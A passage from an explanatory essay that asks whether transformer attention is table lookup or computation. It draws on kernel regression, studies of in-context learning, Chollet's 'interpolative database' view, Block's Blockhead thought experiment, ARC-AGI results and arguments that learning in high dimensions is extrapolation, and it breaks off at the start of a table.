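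The output is still a weighted average, but the weights no longer depend only on closeness. Attention with keys of unequal length behaves like a Gaussian regression that counts some cases several times. Wang and colleagues use this to explain query-key normalisation, which scales queries and keys to length 1. Engineers adopted it because it stabilises the training of large models, but Wang and colleagues argue that it also makes attention a proper local estimator.

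### Where attention departs from the textbook

In textbook kernel regression, a statistician picks a measure of distance and perhaps tunes the bandwidth, whereas a transformer learns which inputs count as near. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) explains that when attention predicts outputs from known cases, it learns its similarity matrix from the outputs as well as the inputs, while textbook similarity depends only on the distance between inputs. Two inputs that are far apart can then count as close if they tend to have the same output.

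The learned similarity can also be asymmetric. Because queries and keys are computed with different matrices, "it" can give a high weight to "chicken" without "chicken" giving a high weight to "it". *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any kernel in a very broad class, which includes asymmetric ones. Such a kernel could measure almost any relation between two tokens, so "similarity" is a loose word for it.

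Tsai and colleagues tested how much the form of the kernel matters. They trained transformers to translate German into English and to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, changing only the part of the kernel that compares the tokens' content. They tested each kernel with separate matrices for queries and keys, and with a shared matrix, which makes the content part symmetric. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better), and the word predictions with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

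| Kernel | BLEU, separate / shared | Perplexity, separate / shared |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the dot product (standard) | 33.98 / 33.78 | 24.10 / 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 / 34.14 | 24.13 / 24.21 |
| Square of the dot product | 32.72 / 32.43 | 25.91 / 26.25 |
| Plain dot product | did not converge | did not converge |

The Gaussian kernel did as well as the standard one, and sharing the matrix made little difference. Tsai and colleagues think the plain dot product failed because it can be negative, which a kernel smoother does not allow. The results suggest that the mismatch between softmax attention and a textbook Gaussian kernel matters little in practice. They don't show that a fully symmetric kernel would be enough, because the experiments didn't change how the model handles word order.

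Word order is another difference. Kernel regression gives the same answer whatever order the cases are in, so a transformer has to add information about position to the vectors it compares. When Tsai and colleagues removed that information from their translation model, its BLEU score fell from 34.71 to 14.47.

The values raise a harder problem for the kernel view. In a regression, the outputs are measurements, and an estimate is good if it comes close to what a new measurement would show. A head's values are not measurements, because they come from a learned matrix, and there is no true value for the head's output to match. The output can literally be called an estimate when the text itself contains inputs and outputs, such as a list of questions with answers, but for an ordinary sentence the term is closer to a metaphor.

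A transformer also runs many of these averages. Shalizi describes each head as a separate kernel smoother, and notes that the matrix joining the heads can only combine their results linearly. Above the first layer, the data being averaged come from earlier layers of the network. He adds that capable researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like what language models do. If he is right, the averaging step alone cannot account for the success of transformers, and the explanation must involve the learned similarity, the other layers or the scale of the training.

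### Kernels that ignore distant cases

Softmax gives every token some weight, and so does a Gaussian kernel. Statisticians also use kernels that fall to exactly zero at some distance. The Epanechnikov kernel, for example, is 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/h² for inputs closer than h and zero for the rest. With h = 1 in the example above, the point at 0 gets zero weight and the estimate at 1.5 is 2.5.

Santos and colleagues show that several existing alternatives to softmax are kernel regressions of this type. Sparsemax, for example, is regression with the Epanechnikov kernel, where the bandwidth is reset for each query so that the weights sum to one. Other kernels give methods between sparsemax and softmax. Keeping only the k highest scores before applying softmax amounts to Gaussian regression on the k nearest neighbours. A model designer can therefore move gradually from averaging all the entries to using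 only a few, while still using kernel regression.

These kernels have been compared in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer that performs kernel regression explicitly. In one task, the models had to infer the rules of an artificial language from sample strings. After training on 40,000 examples, the Gaussian and sparsemax versions both reached 95.4% accuracy, while a plain average of the 16 nearest neighbours reached 86.4%. Weighting the neighbours by closeness clearly helped, but the Gaussian kernel gained nothing by also giving some weight to distant items, which sparsemax ignores.

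Cutting off distant cases helped with long inputs. In a recall task on sequences 64 times longer than those in training, one of the cut-off kernels averaged 25% accuracy, compared with 5% for a Gaussian kernel limited to the 32 nearest neighbours. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can often learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This in-context learning is a good test of the kernel view because the prompt contains input-output pairs, and kernel regression would answer with a weighted average of the example outputs.

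In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (2023), Han, Wang and colleagues looked for this vote in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. In their main test, the prompt contained sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled sentence. For each of the model's 448 heads, they took the largest attention weight on each example, used these weights to average the labels, and compared the winning label with the model's answer. For the best head, the two agreed on 86% or 89% of the test sentences (the paper gives both figures). On five other tasks, the best head for each task agreed with the model 63% to 84% of the time.

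These figures are less impressive than they look, because with two possible labels a random vote would agree about half the time, and picking the best of 448 heads after the fact raises the score. Agreement also doesn't show that the vote produces the answer. The model might classify the new sentence first, and the head might then attend to examples with the same label. Han and colleagues found that the heads with high agreement tended to attend to examples for which the model, given the example alone, would predict similar next words. This is consistent with a kernel that measures similarity of meaning, but also with a model that has already done most of the classifying.

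Han and colleagues name two further facts that their account doesn't explain. Reordering the examples can change a model's answer, but it would not change the result of a weighted vote. Models also often keep working when the labels in the prompt are random, although random labels would make the result of a vote random too. Han and colleagues suggest that the models also draw on what they learned from text in general. If so, kernel regression is only part of how the models do these tasks.

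Theorists have studied much simpler systems, where they can prove what training does. In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave a single softmax attention layer random points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1 at random, and one unlabelled point. The layer had to predict the label of the labelled point nearest to the unlabelled one. They proved that gradient descent reduces the error to zero if the initial weights keep the layer from attending to the unlabelled point's own blank label.

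The trained layer succeeds by making its scores so large that nearly all the weight falls on the nearest point. It still behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule when the test points follow a different distribution on the sphere, as long as the nearest point is clearly closer than any point with a different label. So softmax attention can learn hard lookup when the task rewards it. But Li and colleagues built the task from the nearest-neighbour rule, so the result doesn't show how often processing language requires hard lookup.

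Taking a vote among several neighbours is harder. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, Wu and Cao (2026) studied whether a simplified one-layer transformer can output the majority label among the K nearest points. They proved that for odd K of 3 or more, with at least two other points present, no choice of matrices always gives the right answer in a single pass, even if the distances are clearly separated.

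For example, suppose K = 3, the nearest point has the label +1 and the next two have −1, so the majority is −1. If the weights fall off steeply, say 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the nearest point outweighs the other two combined. If they fall off slowly enough for the three to count almost equally, the fourth and fifth points count nearly as much and can change the result.

The same layer can solve the task if it writes out intermediate steps. At each step it attends to the nearest point it hasn't yet used, adds that point's label to a running total and records its position so that the next step skips it. After K − 1 steps, it adds the last label and gives the answer. Wu and Cao also proved that the layer can learn this method by gradient descent in a simplified training setup. Each step is close to a pure lookup, but together the steps compute something that a single weighted average could not.

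In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) built kernel regression into TabICL, a transformer that classifies new rows of a table after reading labelled rows. They replaced its final network with a kernel, so that every prediction was an explicit weighted average of the known labels, and then trained the model further. On 55 datasets, the version with a Gaussian kernel averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 82.91% for a similar model that kept an ordinary final network.

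The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on the learned similarity. When both methods relied on about the same share of the known rows, nearest neighbours in the model's learned space beat nearest neighbours in the original data by about 5 percentage points. On a diabetes dataset, with five neighbours each, accuracy was 75.3% in the learned space and 68.8% in the original data. The neighbours in the learned space were more alike in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, and less alike in skin thickness.

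The Gaussian version's weights were as spread out as equal weights on about 29% of the known rows, so it did not work by finding one or two matching rows.

Still, the experiment is weaker evidence for the kernel view than the matching accuracies suggest. When the labels are 0 and 1, every probability is a weighted average of them, so requiring the output to be a weighted average rules out almost nothing. The layers below the kernel also process all the labelled rows before computing the vectors it compares, so they could in principle compute the answer, with the final average only reading it out.

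### The training set as the set of cases

So far the cases have been tokens or examples in the current text. In 2020 Pedro Domingos made a more ambitious claim, in which the cases are the model's whole training set. He argued that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, meaning that its output is a sum over the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input.

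The argument concerns how training changes the model's output. Each step changes the weights slightly in response to some examples. The effect of an example on the output for a new input depends on the dot product of two gradients, one for the new input and one for the example. Each gradient measures how the output for that input would respond to small changes in the weights. If the dot product is large, learning from the example also changes the output for the new input. The trained model's output is the untrained model's output plus the sum of these effects over training.

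For a single linear layer, the sum is exact and simple. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber developed this version in 2022. Each training step adds to the layer's matrix the product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ that the layer received. Applied to a new input x, the trained matrix therefore gives

W₀x + e₁(x₁·x) + e₂(x₂·x) + …,

where W₀ is the matrix before training. This has the form of attention without the softmax. The training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values, and x is the query.

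The main objection is that training produces the kernel. The gradients in Domingos's formula depend on the weights at every step, so computing the similarity of two inputs requires training the network first. In the linear-layer formula, every layer after the first receives vectors produced by other trained layers. Saying that a network answers by comparing new inputs with old ones leaves out most of what it learned, which is how to treat the right inputs as alike.

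The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, so the result is also not a weighted average of training labels. In Domingos's formula, the coefficients also change with the new input. The formula applies to any network trained in this way, including one that has learned to add numbers of any size correctly, so it cannot be used to distinguish networks that memorise from networks that have found a general rule.

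### Stored cases and estimated functions

Kernel regression has features of both a table and a calculation. Wang and colleagues make this explicit by describing many kinds of sequence model, including transformers, as working in two steps: a layer first memorises the keys and values by fitting a function from keys to values, then retrieves by applying that function to the query. Linear attention compresses all the pairs into one matrix of fixed size, whereas softmax attention keeps every pair, so its memory grows with the text.

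A fitted straight line can be used after the data are discarded, but a kernel estimator needs the stored cases to make each prediction, which favours the comparison with a table. Keeping the cases also has a practical advantage, which Wang and colleagues demonstrated on a series of 256 vectors whose behaviour changed after the first quarter. Softmax attention with no learned parameters adapted quickly because the old cases were unlike the new queries and got little weight. Linear attention and an ordinary least-squares fit did not adapt because they gave the old cases as much influence as before.

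But the estimator takes a weighted average of the stored outputs instead of returning one of them. In the example with three points, the stored output at x = 1 is 1, while the Gaussian estimator returns 1.21 there with a bandwidth of 0.5 and 1.64 with a bandwidth of 2. A lookup table that did this would be broken, because it is supposed to return the entry exactly. The estimator is supposed to get close to the underlying function, and averaging can help with that because neighbouring outputs may correct an error in the recorded one. The estimate can even be closer to the function than any stored entry is.

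Under the plain definition of retrieval, kernel regression is a very limited kind of computation. It can only average, and it treats the function as flat around each query. In the experiments on tables, the same nearest-neighbour rule gained about 5 percentage points when it used the learned space instead of the original data. The improvement came from the layers that determine which cases count as near, which run before the averaging.

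## The view that interpolating between entries is still table lookup

Before pocket calculators, people who needed a sine usually looked it up in a printed table. Suppose a table lists sines at 10° intervals and a reader needs the sine of 35°. The table gives 0.5000 for 30° and 0.6428 for 40°. Since 35° is halfway between the two angles, the reader takes the average of their sines, 0.5714. The true value is 0.5736, so the error is less than half of one percent.

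The number 0.5714 appears nowhere in the table, but most people would still say the reader got it by using a table. A sceptic can say the same about attention. The reader gave each of two entries a weight of 0.5, and for 33° would have used weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An attention head also takes a weighted average of entries, though it uses more of them and learns how to set the weights. On this view, blending extends a table to more inputs but doesn't make it a different kind of thing.

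### How much interpolation adds

Interpolation can make a short table as accurate as a much longer one. If a table lists sines at angles h radians apart, interpolating between neighbouring entries gives an error of at most h²/8. For a table with 91 entries, one per degree from 0 to 90, that is less than 0.00004. A reader who took the nearest entry instead would need about 20,600 entries for the same accuracy.

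Interpolation lets a sine table store fewer entries because the sine changes smoothly, so nearby angles have similar sines. No single entry contains that fact. A phone book is also an ordered table, but averaging two neighbouring phone numbers does not give the number of a person whose name falls between them.

A third method uses no stored sines. With the angle x in radians, the formula x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 gives 0.5736 for 35°, which is correct to four decimal places. Almost everyone would call this calculating, but the formula also contains stored numbers, such as 1/6 and 1/120. So relying on stored numbers can't be what makes a method a lookup.

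### Where lookup ends

One way to distinguish lookup from computation is by size, as the cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King do in their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*. A lookup table needs an entry for every possible input, so it grows with the number of inputs. What they call a compact procedure takes far less information to specify than the table it replaces. The sine formula is a compact procedure, unlike the table with 20,600 entries. The table with 91 entries and an interpolation rule falls somewhere between them, so by this standard interpolation moves a table part of the way towards computation.

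Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguishes memorisation from generalisation by the type of task. The team had tried to find out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. It isolated five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that do this, but could not explain how they work. In a post about this failure, the team defines a pure memorisation task as one in which known cases don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing which basketball team LeBron James plays for doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. In a generalisation task, the cases share features that carry over to new ones. Many tasks are a mixture. Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a learner has to memorise "children".

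By this definition, completing a phone book is pure memorisation, but completing a sine table is not. Interpolating between phone book entries is useless because neighbouring entries have nothing in common. So where interpolation gives good answers, the task contains a pattern and the system makes some use of it, which counts against saying that the system only repeats what it has stored.

The team also shows that any network can be described as a lookup table if its set of inputs is finite. One can list each neuron's output for every input, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network's output is then a sum of these tables. This description is exact, but it applies equally to networks that generalise well and networks that memorise. Networks that generalise often have a more useful description, because a neuron may respond to a meaningful feature that many inputs share,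 such as a vertical edge in a picture. A network that only memorises has no such features, except ones that don't affect the answer.

The sceptic therefore needs to make a claim about how a language model gets its answers or which inputs it can handle, because showing that someone could rewrite the model as a table is not enough.

### Chollet's continuous database

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, François Chollet (2023), who created the deep learning library Keras, describes language models as databases that interpolate. He begins with word2vec, which researchers at Google built in 2013. It gave every word a vector and adjusted the vectors so that words that often occur together would have a large dot product. The vectors supported a kind of arithmetic that nobody had trained the system to do. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point close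 to "queen".

In Chollet's account, transformers organise tokens by the same principle, with each attention layer pulling together vectors that are already close. He says that, as a result, a small move in the vector space changes the meaning only a little, and a point halfway between two vectors has a meaning in between. He attributes the second property to each layer building its space by interpolating between vectors from the previous one.

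A language model is then like a database that people query with prompts, except that its contents form a continuous space instead of separate entries, so a user can explore the points between the stored ones. Chollet concludes that it can return much more than training stored in it. Interpolation can produce hallucinations as well as valid generalisations, so some of the output is wrong or meaningless.

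The database Chollet describes also stores programs, by which he means complicated functions that turn some vectors into others. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" act as a key that picks out a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. A slightly different wording picks out a neighbouring program that behaves a little differently, which is why people have to try several prompts to find a good one. Chollet thinks a system that understood the request would not need this search. He presents the database as one useful way, among several, to think about language models.

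His explanation of the in-between meanings is incomplete. Averaging vectors always produces a vector that lies between them, but its meaning may not lie between theirs. He says that small moves in word2vec's space also made small changes in meaning, and word2vec had no attention. Its training had arranged the vectors so that distance reflected how words are used.

The king and queen example isn't interpolation either, if interpolation means taking a weighted average. Suppose "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 1) and "king" at (1, 0). Then king − man + woman is (1, 1), which is outside the triangle formed by the three words. This expression gives "man" a weight of −1, and softmax weights are never negative.

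The stored programs make an even bigger difference, because after retrieving a program, the model has to run it on a poem that may be completely new. Under the plain definitions of retrieval and computation, running it is computation, because the rewritten poem was not in the store. Block's machine stores finished replies, whereas Chollet's database is more like a computer with a large library of software, which does more than look things up.

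*Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet's textbook, nevertheless takes the stricter view that "the only thing you can do with a static database is information retrieval." It counts a trained network as such a database because the network is a curve fitted to data, and its contents no longer change. Chollet then compares systems by how far they can generalise. A dict, Python's lookup table, can't handle anything it wasn't given. A deep network has "local generalization", so it can recognise a new photograph of a cat but may classify a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. People have "extreme generalization" and can cope with situations unlike any they have met. Even in this account, interpolation lets a network generalise further than a plain table.

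Chollet uses addition to show what interpolation is bad at. He says a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but keeps making occasional mistakes, because it interpolates between known sums instead of learning the exact method. The problems 49 + 50 and 49 + 51 differ by one in a single digit, but their answers, 99 and 100, have no digits in common, so neighbouring sums are a poor guide to the digits of a new one.

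This shows that interpolating between strings of digits is a bad way to add, but not that a trained network has to add that way. The textbook's figure of only about 70% accuracy for large language models adding numbers is also badly out of date, now that AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics.

### Retrieval and synthesis

Shalizi's case for kernel regression concerned the mathematics of attention. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the slides of a talk from March, Shalizi (2026) later made a broader claim about what generative AI produces. He argues that generative AI is "information retrieval and synthesis" and that it works by formula. He thinks much of human culture is formulaic too, and that this is fine. Because he regards formulas as traditions, he concludes that generative AI is a mechanised form of tradition.

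Shalizi's first example comes from a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who used influence functions to investigate how language models generalise. An influence function estimates how much a particular training text affected a particular output. Shalizi traces a passage shown in the study to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

Evidence of this kind can show that an output depends heavily on certain texts, but that influence alone doesn't show that the model found a stored item and returned it. A writer can, for example, take most of an essay's ideas from one book without looking up a single sentence in it.

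Shalizi's thesis also differs from the claim that language models are lookup tables because it includes "synthesis", and combining retrieved material into something new counts as computation under the plain definition. He cites *The Singer of Tales*, Albert Lord's 1960 study of oral epic poets, who used stock phrases to compose as they performed. They relied on a large store of traditional material, but they also had to choose phrases that suited the story and fit the metre, which takes more than a table of phrases.

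The sceptic whom Millière and Buckner describe makes a more directly testable claim, that language models become unreliable on problems unlike their training examples. The evidence is that small changes to a problem's wording or structure can make performance collapse. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. According to Chollet, models usually got this right with the numbers common in online versions of the riddle, and often got it wrong with others.

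A system that had stored answers to the common versions would make exactly these mistakes. However, the evidence shows where a model succeeds without showing how. A model could carry out a long calculation that happens to work only on familiar problems. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

They also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's initial training on token prediction that it only predicts tokens. Inferring from the averaging in attention heads that a transformer only interpolates would be a similar mistake. In both cases, someone would be drawing a conclusion about the whole system from a fact about one part, without studying what the whole system does.

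### Blockhead with interpolation

Suppose a version of Block's machine could blend the replies stored under similar conversations. Whether it would still be a mindless table depends on which features made the original seem mindless.

A table has no answer for an input it doesn't list. Block's machine avoids this problem because its list covers everything an interrogator could type in an hour, but any table that someone could build would have gaps. Interpolation fills them, though it may fill them badly. Chollet recalls that for some months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, which is the right answer to the well-known trick question about one kilo of each. A table that required an exact match would have found no entry for the altered question and returned nothing.

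With interpolation, it is also no longer true that someone supplied every answer in advance. If the improved machine blended two of the programmers' puns into a good third one, nobody would have thought of that pun before. A sceptic might reply that the entries and the blending rule still fix every answer beforehand, but so does the formula for the sine, and so does any program without an element of chance. Block accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, so he can't deny that a machine is intelligent just because its answers follow from how someone built it.

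The size of the table is a harder problem. Interpolation reduced the sine table from about 20,600 entries to 91, but the sine depends on only one number. With 91 steps for each number, a function of two numbers needs a grid of 8,281 entries, and a function of ten needs about 4 × 10¹⁹. Conversations vary in far more than ten ways, so interpolating over a grid would still leave a table too large to build. A small enough machine also needs a way to discard most of the differences between conversations and keep the ones that matter, which averaging doesn't provide.

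Averaging doesn't make the machine sensitive to structure either. Block's machine treats each conversation as a string of characters to match, and makes no use of how sentences are built from parts. If the improved machine measured similarity by counting shared words, it would give "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" the same blend of replies. A better measure of similarity could tell them apart, but the improvement would then come from the measure rather than the averaging.

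Trained language models do have this kind of sensitivity. Millière and Buckner use the example "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. They describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) that trained models only on sentences whose subject and verb were next to each other. The models still matched the verb to its subject in new sentences with many words between them. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal vectors, and the model became worse at choosing the correct verb form.

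This second result shows that the model relied on an intermediate feature that many sentences share. Google DeepMind's team argues that pure memorisation lacks such features, so these models don't choose verbs by pure lookup in the team's sense. But the result doesn't show that blending is responsible, because the vectors already contain information about grammatical number when a later head averages them.

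Interpolation therefore removes the gaps, and also the need for someone to have thought of each answer. It makes the table smaller, but still unmanageably large, and the machine remains as insensitive to structure as before. Block said that what the machine really lacked was rich processing, and interpolation adds only a few multiplications and additions per reply. If he was right that the original machine has the intelligence of a toaster, the interpolating version seems unlikely to be much more intelligent.

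### Arranging the space

The main reply to the sceptic is that blending works only in a space where the points between entries mean something, and most ways of writing down language don't provide one. For example, if you replace each letter of "rich" and "poor" with its position in the alphabet and average the two words letter by letter, you get "qlim", which means nothing in English even though there are many levels of wealth between rich and poor.

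Such averages are useful only if the words have vectors arranged so that the midpoint of "rich" and "poor" stands for a moderate income. In a transformer, the learned matrices and the layers below an attention head produce these vectors. The reply to the sceptic is that most of the computation may happen there, with averaging as an easy last step. The comparison with a table would then be fair for the last step but leave out the computation that makes it useful.

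The sceptic can answer that training did this work beforehand. Mathematicians likewise calculated the entries in the printed sine table, and a reader who interpolates between them doesn't have to know any trigonometry. Shalizi's slides quote the historian Jacques Barzun, who makes a similar distinction. Barzun describes intellect as "intelligence stored up and made into habits of discipline", and gives the example of the alphabet, which took successive acts of intelligence to create but is now a tool that anyone can use. A trained model might be such a tool, in which case training would be the intelligent part and running the model would be a way of using the results.

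Whether attention is retrieval or computation depends on what is left to do after the learning is over, so the timing of the learning can't settle the question alone. Someone who learned to add at six still adds when they work out a bill at forty.

A printed table leaves very little to work out, because the angles are in order and anyone can see that 35 lies between 30 and 40. A new sentence doesn't come with a position among the sentences a model has seen. Suppose the reader of the sine table needs the sine of the angle between the hands of a clock at ten past three. The hour hand is 95° past twelve and the minute hand is 60° past, so the angle is 35°. The reader has to work this out before using the table.

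Training fixes a transformer's matrices, but the model computes the vectors for each text, layer by layer, only when it processes that text. Much of the arranging therefore happens when the model runs. This weakens the comparison with a printed table, which is fully arranged before anyone consults it.

The model computes these vectors by running programs that training stored, so a sceptic could say that everything it does still comes from the store. The same is true of a calculator, and of the person reading the clock, who learned in childhood what the hands mean. If running a stored program on a new input counts as table lookup, so does almost everything a machine does. To make an interesting claim, the sceptic has to identify something the model can't do. Chollet argues that the model can't put together a new program when none of the stored ones fits.

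### What Chollet holds in 2026

Chollet has built a series of tests around this claim, starting in 2019 with the one now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising the answer to one should not help with another.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an ARC Prize Foundation paper that lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, distinguishes base language models from reasoning models. According to the paper, base models, which answer without first working through the problem, are limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval" of patterns in their training data. Reasoning models, which work through the problem before answering, have some ability to handle new tasks, but this ability still depends on what the model knows. They do well in areas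 where the base model has enough knowledge and the model can get exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. The paper holds that people's reasoning isn't limited by their knowledge in this way.

This position is weaker than the one in his textbook, which treats deep learning models in general as static databases. Chollet has been less careful about the distinction in conversation. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, a March 2026 interview in Fast Company Middle East, he said that current models are "reliant on memorization and retrieval". He also said that they contain more knowledge than a person but are very poor at recombining it to make sense of something new.

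The ARC Prize Foundation also offers an explanation for reasoning models' high scores on the first two tests. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, nearly every test puzzle will be close to one the model has practised. This is the interpolation the sceptic describes, in a table with few gaps between entries.

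The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model's written reasoning matched numbers to colours as the puzzles do, for example 3 to green, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about the puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it solved any given puzzle by interpolating between others.

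The third test was supposed to be harder to prepare for. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, while human testers could solve every game. Chollet said in the interview that the models were lost because they had never played these games or any like them.

Six months later, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

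Writing down the rules of an unfamiliar game and planning with them looks a lot like putting together a new program. A sceptic could suspect that the model had practised on many similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier tests. But if such practice lets a model work out the rules of a new game in fewer moves than most people need, it has learned a general method, which isn't what people mean by an entry in a table.

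A reasoning model is a base model with further training, and both take the same softmax-weighted averages. If Chollet is right that base models are limited to retrieval and reasoning models are not, the averaging can't be the cause of that limit.

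## The argument that learning in high dimensions is almost always extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by a standard definition, neural networks almost never interpolate, because nearly every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs. If they are right, this geometric fact is enough to refute sceptics who say that networks only interpolate between their training examples.

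The argument covers all neural networks, and the experiments testing it used images and a network without attention heads. The argument is about the convex hull of the training inputs, so it is compatible with each attention head's output staying in the convex hull of that head's values.

### The argument step by step

Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation as occurring when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs or on its boundary. A computer can check this by searching for a weighted average of the training inputs that equals the new input.

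*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this definition, and had noted that under it, generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the new data come from the same source as the training data.

The next step is a theorem about random points, which Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi published in 1988. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the theorem covers N training points and one new point, all picked at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that the new point lies in the hull approaches one if N is above

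2^(d/2) / d

and approaches zero if N is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points. At 512 dimensions, the length of the vectors in the first transformer, it is about 10⁷⁴. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about a million training images, each made up of 150,528 numbers.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's models are extrapolating. They add that, since some of these models outperform people, extrapolation isn't necessarily something to avoid, and whether a model is extrapolating doesn't indicate how well it generalises.

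### How many points it takes to enclose a new one

Laura Ruis (2021), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, illustrates why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose each number in an input can range from 0 to 3, and the hull covers the range from 1 to 2 in each dimension. With two numbers per input, the hull is a square that covers 1/9 of the possible area. With three, it is a cube that covers 1/27 of the volume. With 100, the share is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

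For points in a ball of radius 1, a short proof gives an upper limit on the chance. Suppose the new point x is a weighted average of the training points x₁ to x_N. Then x·x is the same weighted average of the dot products x·x₁ to x·x_N. An average can't be larger than its largest term, so at least one training point xᵢ has x·xᵢ ≥ x·x. Geometrically, this means that x lies in a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the big ball to xᵢ. The smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most 1/2^d of the big one. There are N such balls, one for each training point, so the chance that x lies in the hull is at most

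N / 2^d.

For d = 100 and N = 10¹³, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁷. The theorem as Balestriero and colleagues state it must therefore be wrong, because it implies that the chance should approach one as soon as N passes the threshold.

Bárány and Füredi had answered a different question, whether any of the N points lies in the hull of the others. Each point has a chance of at most about N/2^d of doing so, which makes the expected number of such points at most about N²/2^d. This number stays small until N gets close to 2^(d/2), which is roughly their threshold.

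Enclosing one particular new point takes far more data. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that the chance of enclosing it approaches e^(−x) if N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2). An even chance corresponds to x = 0.69, which for d = 100 requires roughly 10⁹³ points. The mistake therefore made the case for extrapolation look weaker than it is.

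Real data don't fill a ball evenly, though, and the number of points needed depends heavily on how the data are spread. If the training points are random corners of a cube, for example, their hull fills most of the cube once there are about 1.21^d of them, according to a result that Bonnet and colleagues cite. For d = 100, that is only about 240 million points. The growth is still exponential, but we can't use the theorems to calculate how many photographs it would take to enclose a new one.

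### Curved surfaces

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, since almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static. Many researchers think photographs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. If this number is small, one might expect new photographs to fall among old ones after all.

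A circle shows why this doesn't follow. One coordinate, the angle, is enough to specify a position on it. If the training points lie at every degree around the circle, their hull is a polygon with 360 sides, and every other point on the circle lies just outside it. A new point at 40.5° is very close to the training points at 40° and 41°, but it still counts as extrapolation. Even with more training points, every other point on the circle would still lie outside the hull.

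Balestriero and colleagues tested the effect of curvature on artificial data, basing their estimates on 500,000 random trials. They first drew points from a Gaussian distribution in two to seven dimensions. Ruis reads their graph as showing that about 10 training points had an even chance of enclosing a new point in two dimensions, while about 250 were needed in seven. The researchers then drew points from a single winding curve, whose intrinsic dimension is 1. The number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through.

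In the third test, the points filled a flat four-dimensional space, which the researchers placed inside spaces of five, six and seven dimensions. This time the extra dimensions did not change the chance of interpolation. That chance therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. For the circle, this is the two-dimensional plane, although the circle itself has one dimension.

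### Images and learned features

Balestriero and colleagues then tested three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They kept either a patch from the centre of each image or a blurred and shrunken version of the whole, and measured what share of the test images fell in the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more numbers per image, and was negligible well before they reached the full images.

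A defender of interpolation can reply that networks don't compare raw pixels but compute features first, and perhaps interpolate between those. To test this, the researchers used ResNet-18, which represents each image with 512 features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and repeated the measurement, once with a network trained on ImageNet and once with an untrained network. They also tried random mixtures of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull for each number of features.

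| Test images | Random mixtures of pixels | Untrained network | Trained network |
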